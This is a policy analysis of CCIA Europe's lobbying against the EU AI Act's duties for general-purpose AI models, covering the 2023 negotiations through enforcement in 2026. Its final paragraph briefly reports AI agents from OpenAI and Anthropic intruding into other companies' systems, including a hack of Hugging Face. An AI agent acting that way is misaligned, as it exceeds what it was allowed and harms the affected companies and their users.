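The group counted 277 meetings on AI held by members of Parliament in 2023, of which 185, or two-thirds, were with industry. On 12 October, Parltrack, a project that collects data on Parliament's work, gathered the meetings that members had declared. The researchers selected those whose title or related file mentioned AI in any language, then sorted the lobbyists by type using public information. The count leaves out meetings that members did not declare or described without mentioning AI. It also leaves out any held after 12 October, and so the whole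 dispute over the non-paper.

The figures show that industry had far more access than its critics did, but they do not measure CCIA Europe's effect. The group that counted the meetings did not report a separate total for CCIA Europe. Its count covered meetings with the Commission and Parliament, but national governments blocked the tiers. The Commission, where industry's share of meetings was highest, responded to the non-paper by trying to save the two-tier structure.

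### Opposition and compromise

Parliament's reaction was hostile. Euractiv (2023) quoted a Parliament official calling the non-paper "a declaration of war". Voss, a conservative who had often sided with industry on the scope of the Act, wrote that Parliament could not accept it. He added that even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information duties, which was what Parliament was asking for.

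But Parliament could not outvote the three governments. The Council approves laws by a qualified majority, which requires the support of countries with at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. Nearly half of that population lives in France, Germany and Italy, so they needed only one more government to block a text. By 21 November, no majority was in sight for binding rules on foundation models, according to Table.Media's *MPs reject waiver on regulation of foundation models* (2023).

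In AI4People's *The AI Act and the defense of the public good* (2023), a letter dated 26 November, experts said they were "shocked" by the three governments' position, which they believed served "non-European interests". Euronews reported that they had sent the letter to Macron, the Italian prime minister Giorgia Meloni and the German chancellor Olaf Scholz. Two days later, another group of AI experts warned the German government that dropping foundation models from the Act would be a "historic failure". Agnès Callamard, secretary general of Amnesty International, urged the three countries not to give in to the industry and called the choice between innovation and regulation a "false dichotomy". In the letter behind Open Markets Institute's *Major researchers, think tanks, CSOs support Spanish foundation models risk management approach*, the signatories supported the presidency's plan as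 a balanced refinement of Parliament's position.

The Commission had already offered a compromise on 19 November, the day after the non-paper. It replaced the term "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model" and required developers to provide the model cards the governments had proposed. It also kept a second tier for models with systemic risk, which the three governments had rejected. TIME described the only additional requirement for that tier as a non-binding code of conduct, while Kohn and van Neerven report extra monitoring obligations. The draft did not mention sanctions. Negotiators discussed it on 21 November and treated it as the new basis for talks, though they did not formally agree to it.

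Parliament then moved some way towards the governments' position. Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock* reports that, at a technical meeting on 27 November, Parliament's negotiators were willing to accept a code of conduct if the law also contained basic duties, such as giving downstream companies technical information. They still wanted binding rules on cybersecurity, testing and environmental impact for models with systemic risk. The presidency replied that it did not intend to go beyond codes.

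Its draft of the next day, in the Council of the European Union's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023), was firmer than that reply suggested. It put the duties in the law itself and made the codes only a way to comply, whereas under the non-paper the codes would have contained the rules. The Commission would have to approve a code before developers could rely on it, and a developer that did not follow an approved code would have to show another adequate means of compliance.

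The governments did gain a footnote calling for a recital (an explanatory passage in the law's preamble) on the use of model cards. The presidency also asked member states whether they could accept an exemption for open-source models without systemic risk. Such an exemption would have suited Mistral because it had released its first model openly.

The draft allowed developers to use "self- or co-regulatory instruments" as an alternative to an approved code. This resembles the "co-regulatory process" that CCIA and its partners had requested on 27 November. Their statement is unlikely to be the source, however, because the presidency issued its text only a day later. The member states' ambassadors were due to consider the draft on 1 December, five days before the final trilogue.

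## The December 2023 deal and the warning about innovation

At the final trilogue, the negotiators kept both tiers and the model-level obligations that CCIA Europe had opposed.

### What the Act requires of model developers

The duties for all GPAI models largely follow the presidency's draft of 28 November. The European Commission's *Article 53*, the official text with amendments up to July 2026, requires technical documentation, information for downstream providers, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. Developers must give the documentation to the AI Office or national authorities on request, and their copyright policy must include a way to detect and respect rightsholders' opt-outs.

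Developers of open-source models owe only the copyright policy and the summary, unless the model has systemic risk.

For models with systemic risk, *Article 55*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, keeps the draft's further duties on risk mitigation, incident reporting and security, which extends to the model's physical infrastructure. Developers must also evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. Meyer's December 2023 summary of the deal also included energy efficiency rules for these models, but Article 55 does not.

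The lower tier starts with fairly small models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model that can generate language, images or video may count as a GPAI model if its training took more than 10²³ operations. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens would reach that threshold at about 1.1 billion parameters.

| What CCIA Europe had asked for | What the Act contains |
|---|---|
| Rules only for high-risk uses | Duties for every GPAI model, whatever its use |
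| No heavier duties for a few large models | A second tier for models with systemic risk |
| No new copyright duties | A copyright policy and a public summary of training content |
| Developers to share essential information with companies that use their models | A binding duty to do so |
| A "co-regulatory process" | Codes of practice as one way to show compliance |

The association lost on the points it had argued hardest. The codes of practice were a partial gain, because industry would help write the details, but the duties stayed in the law. For example, a hospital software firm whose supplier's model handles Romanian notes badly now has a legal claim to information about the model's limitations, though the supplier still has no general duty to fix the problem.

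### CCIA Europe's two statements

In its press release of 9 December, CCIA Europe welcomed one change, which allowed developers to demonstrate that a system does not pose a high risk. The Act treats whole areas, such as recruitment, as sensitive, and this change lets harmless products in those areas avoid the full requirements. A program that only converts CVs into a standard format might qualify, but one that ranks candidates would not. The release did not mention codes of practice.

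CCIA Europe made two warnings and hedged both. It complained of "stringent obligations on developers of cutting-edge technologies that underpin many downstream systems" and concluded that the Act was "likely to slow-down innovation in Europe". The second warning concerned other parts of the law. CCIA Europe said that certain low-risk systems would face strict requirements and others a ban, which "could lead to an exodus of European AI companies and talent". It did not name the systems.

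Its two spokesmen made broader claims. Friedlaender wrote of "potentially disastrous consequences for the European economy", and de Champris said the Act "might even end up chasing away" the European champions the EU wanted to support.

Meyer's article in Fortune made the prediction firmer, reporting that CCIA claimed the "stringent obligations" would slow down innovation and "lead to an exodus". The article omitted both hedges and attributed the exodus to the duties on developers instead of to the high-risk rules and bans.

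CCIA Europe had softened its criticism by February 2024. When the member states' ambassadors approved the final text, the association did not repeat the warning about an exodus. It said that many rules remained unclear and "could slow down the development and roll-out of innovative AI applications", and that proper implementation would be "crucial".

### How duties might slow innovation

Neither statement explains how the harm would happen. The argument seems to be that documentation, testing and legal review cost money, so developers will release models later in Europe or train fewer of them, and companies and researchers will eventually move somewhere cheaper.

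The argument that higher costs would drive developers out of Europe is weak, because the Act applies to anyone who puts a model on the EU market, wherever they are based. A Paris developer that moved to San Francisco would have the same duties for every model it sold in Europe, and could escape them only by giving up its European customers. If the duties are a serious burden, developers are therefore more likely to delay or cancel European launches than to relocate. A founder might still leave because investors dislike European regulation in general, but it would be hard to attribute that to the duties on models.

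Jeannette Gorzala, vice president of the European AI Forum, expected the opposite effect. She told the news site Sifted, as Meyer reported, that the provisions for smaller players would "fortify and empower the European AI startup ecosystem". The deal provided for regulatory sandboxes, where small firms can develop and test systems under official supervision before release. Most start-ups also build on someone else's model, so they gain from a rule that requires the developer to explain that model.

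Her organisation was less happy with how the EU implemented the law. In October 2025 the European AI Forum (2025) called the timeline "quite ambitious" and warned that the technical standards for high-risk systems would come too late. In a later statement from the forum, its president, Daniel Abbou, welcomed the Commission's plan to delay the high-risk rules, saying it answered a "long-standing demand by numerous European start-ups". Small firms could therefore support duties on their suppliers while finding their own hard to meet.

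### What compliance costs

The best-known cost estimates concern high-risk systems. With its 2021 proposal, the Commission estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, and verification another €3,000 to €7,500. Together that is 5 to 9 per cent of the system's value. The consultants who supported the Commission's assessment estimated that a company building a quality management system from nothing would pay much more, €193,000 to €330,000 at the start and about €71,000 a year afterwards. A small company could reasonably worry about that, but the cost comes from regulating uses, which CCIA Europe had said it wanted.

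There is less evidence on compliance costs for foundation models. Stanford's researchers had judged most disclosures cheap but could not estimate the cost of the obligations for the most capable models. Still, a rough calculation shows which developers a fixed cost would noticeably affect.

- A model at the 10²³ threshold would occupy one modern AI chip, running at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, for about 69,000 hours. At $2 an hour, that costs about $140,000.
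- GPT-4 cost about $78 million in computing power to train, according to an estimate in Stanford University's AI Index.

If lawyers and documentation cost each developer $50,000, this would add more than a third to the small model's computing bill and less than 0.1 per cent to GPT-4's. Even if the systemic-risk duties cost $5 million, they would add only about 6 per cent to GPT-4's bill. The cost argument is therefore strongest for small developers in the lower tier, especially those that keep their models closed and so cannot use the open-source exemption. It is much weaker for the upper tier, which CCIA Europe had attacked as a penalty for success.

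Developers also spend little on these duties because they barely perform them. In August 2026, a year after the duties began to apply, Euractiv reported in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that many developers had published only cursory summaries of their training data, or none.

### Who signed the code of practice

The Commission published the code of practice for GPAI models on 10 July 2025. Signing was voluntary, so developers that objected to the details could decline. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed, as did Mistral and Aleph Alpha, the two European companies that had featured most in the 2023 dispute. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

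Meta refused to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, announced that Google would sign but warned that the Act and the code risked slowing the development and deployment of AI in Europe.

Mistral was also ambivalent. Mensch was among more than 40 European executives who asked the EU that July to pause the Act for two years, yet his company signed the code the same month. Signing shows that a company preferred the code to proving compliance in some other way, and suggests that it found the duties bearable, but it may still have thought they were not worth the burden.

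### Delayed launches

Companies did hold AI products back from Europe, but in the best-known cases they blamed laws other than the AI Act. In June 2024, Apple announced that it would not bring Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, to the EU that year, citing the Digital Markets Act, which regulates competition on large platforms. It released the features on European iPhones in spring 2025. That same June, Meta postponed its AI assistant in Europe after the Irish data protection regulator asked it to delay training on Facebook and Instagram posts.

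A month later Meta said it would withhold its coming multimodal Llama models, which process images as well as text, because of the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". Axios, which broke the story, reported that Meta's difficulty was with training on Europeans' data under the General Data Protection Regulation, not with the AI Act, although the decision resembles what CCIA Europe had warned of.

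Meta's licence for these models also gave European companies an unusual reason to move, because it excluded firms with their principal place of business in the EU. A start-up that moved its headquarters to London would have got the licence. People in Europe could still use products that others had built with the models. Meta chose to impose this restriction, which the AI Act did not require.

The timing is a further reason for caution, because the duties on GPAI models did not apply until 2 August 2025 and could have influenced these decisions only if companies anticipated them. Companies also have an interest in blaming regulation for a late product, and outsiders can rarely check whether the product was otherwise ready.

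### Funding and relocation

Mistral, which Cédric O had said the Act could "kill", grew quickly. The newsletter in which Meyer reported the exodus warning also carried news that Mistral had raised €385 million at a valuation of $2 billion. In September 2025, a month after the GPAI duties began to apply, Mistral raised €1.7 billion at a valuation of €11.7 billion. The Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML led the round.

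Aleph Alpha retreated from competing to build large general-purpose models. Its founder, Andrulis, gave a commercial reason in September 2024, telling Bloomberg that a European language model was not enough to sustain a business. The company moved towards helping governments and firms use AI, including models that others had trained.

In five statements on the Act between June 2025 and May 2026, CCIA Europe named no company that had left Europe. Its warning of an exodus, which concerned bans and high-risk rules, cannot yet be fully tested. Eight bans have applied since February 2025, according to the European Commission, but the main high-risk rules will not apply before December 2027.

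This evidence does not prove that the Act was harmless. Mistral might have grown faster without it, and some founders may have started companies elsewhere without telling anyone why. Nor does Mistral's success show that the Act helped, since investors also wanted a European alternative to American suppliers. Measuring the Act's effect would require a comparison group of similar developers that it does not cover, but it covers every major developer that sells models in Europe. The evidence up to December 2026 is enough to reject the confident version of the warning in Fortune, but not to determine whether the duties slowed innovation a little, which is all that CCIA Europe had called likely.

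### From a pause to a higher threshold

CCIA Europe's first response to the approaching GPAI duties came on 26 June 2025, when it urged EU leaders to "stop-the-clock" on the Act, including the rules for GPAI models due to apply on 2 August, because essential guidance was missing. The complaint was fair, since the Act had set a deadline of 2 May for the code of practice and the final version appeared only 23 days before the duties began to apply. The Commission kept to the August date anyway.

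CCIA Europe remained critical after the code was published, calling it a "disproportionate burden" and objecting to the provisions on external evaluations. It said the copyright chapter had "worsened", with new requirements for handling complaints and for search engines. It also argued that signatories were at a disadvantage compared with companies that did not sign. This is an odd complaint because the code is voluntary, and a company that expected a disadvantage could decline to sign, as Meta did.

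On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws that included a delay to the high-risk rules. CCIA Europe's *Digital Omnibus* (2025) welcomed the delay but regretted that the Commission had not raised the "outdated compute threshold" for systemic risk. A higher threshold would put fewer models in the upper tier, which CCIA Europe had opposed altogether in 2023. The paper also called for changes to the wording that extends the copyright duties beyond the EU.

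CCIA Europe did not pursue even that request in its detailed paper two months later, *Position Paper on the European Commission’s Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). None of the paper's eight recommendations would repeal or reduce the duties on GPAI models. CCIA Europe also welcomes a plan to give the AI Office sole charge of systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. Google or Meta would then deal with one regulator instead of many.

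The Act already offered small and medium-sized firms some relief, and the Omnibus proposal would extend simpler paperwork and adapted penalties to somewhat larger companies, which the EU calls small mid-caps. In January 2026 the association asked for the same relief for all companies. "Using company size as a proxy for risk is deeply flawed and discriminatory", it wrote in its paper. Friedlaender had used similar reasoning about asymmetry in October 2023 to argue that safety requirements should apply to everyone.

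When negotiators agreed the amendments in May 2026, CCIA Europe's *AI Omnibus* (2026) called the delay to the high-risk rules "the bare minimum". It objected that providers would still have to register systems they had shown not to be high-risk, a requirement attached to the provision CCIA Europe had welcomed in 2023. Its other objections concerned the labelling of AI-generated content, and it did not mention the duties on GPAI models.

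Some academics shared its disappointment. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Act over-regulates high-risk systems and that the Omnibus changed little of substance. The Council gave the Omnibus final approval in June (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026).

### The law in December 2026

The duties on GPAI models have applied since 2 August 2025 to models released on or after that date. Developers of older models generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Omnibus moved the main high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices, but it did not change the GPAI timetable.

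For the first year the AI Office could not enforce these duties. Since 2 August 2026, according to the law firm WSGR, it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and order a developer to reduce risks. In serious cases it can have a model withdrawn from the market. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum fine is therefore a larger share of turnover for small companies. It is 15 per cent for a company with a turnover of €100 million and 3 per cent for any company above €500 million.

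The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a dedicated service that downstream providers can use to report a model developer they suspect of breaking the rules. The hospital software firm could use it if its supplier refused to explain the model.

The AI Office has few people for this work. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) counted 36 staff in the office's evaluation unit. The think tank Pour Demain recommended that the EU employ at least 160 people to supervise GPAI models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

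The AI Office nevertheless began quickly. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates its first formal requests to 24 August 2026. According to Euractiv, the Office asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent model theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. A company can be fined just for not answering.

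The first hard case concerned conduct that CCIA Europe had not addressed in its 2023 arguments. Shortly before the AI Act's enforcement powers took effect, an OpenAI agent (a model acting on its own through software tools) hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* reported that the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, criticised Europe's response as "silence". By mid-October the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' intrusions into other companies, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Lawyers disagreed about whether the Act covers such incidents.
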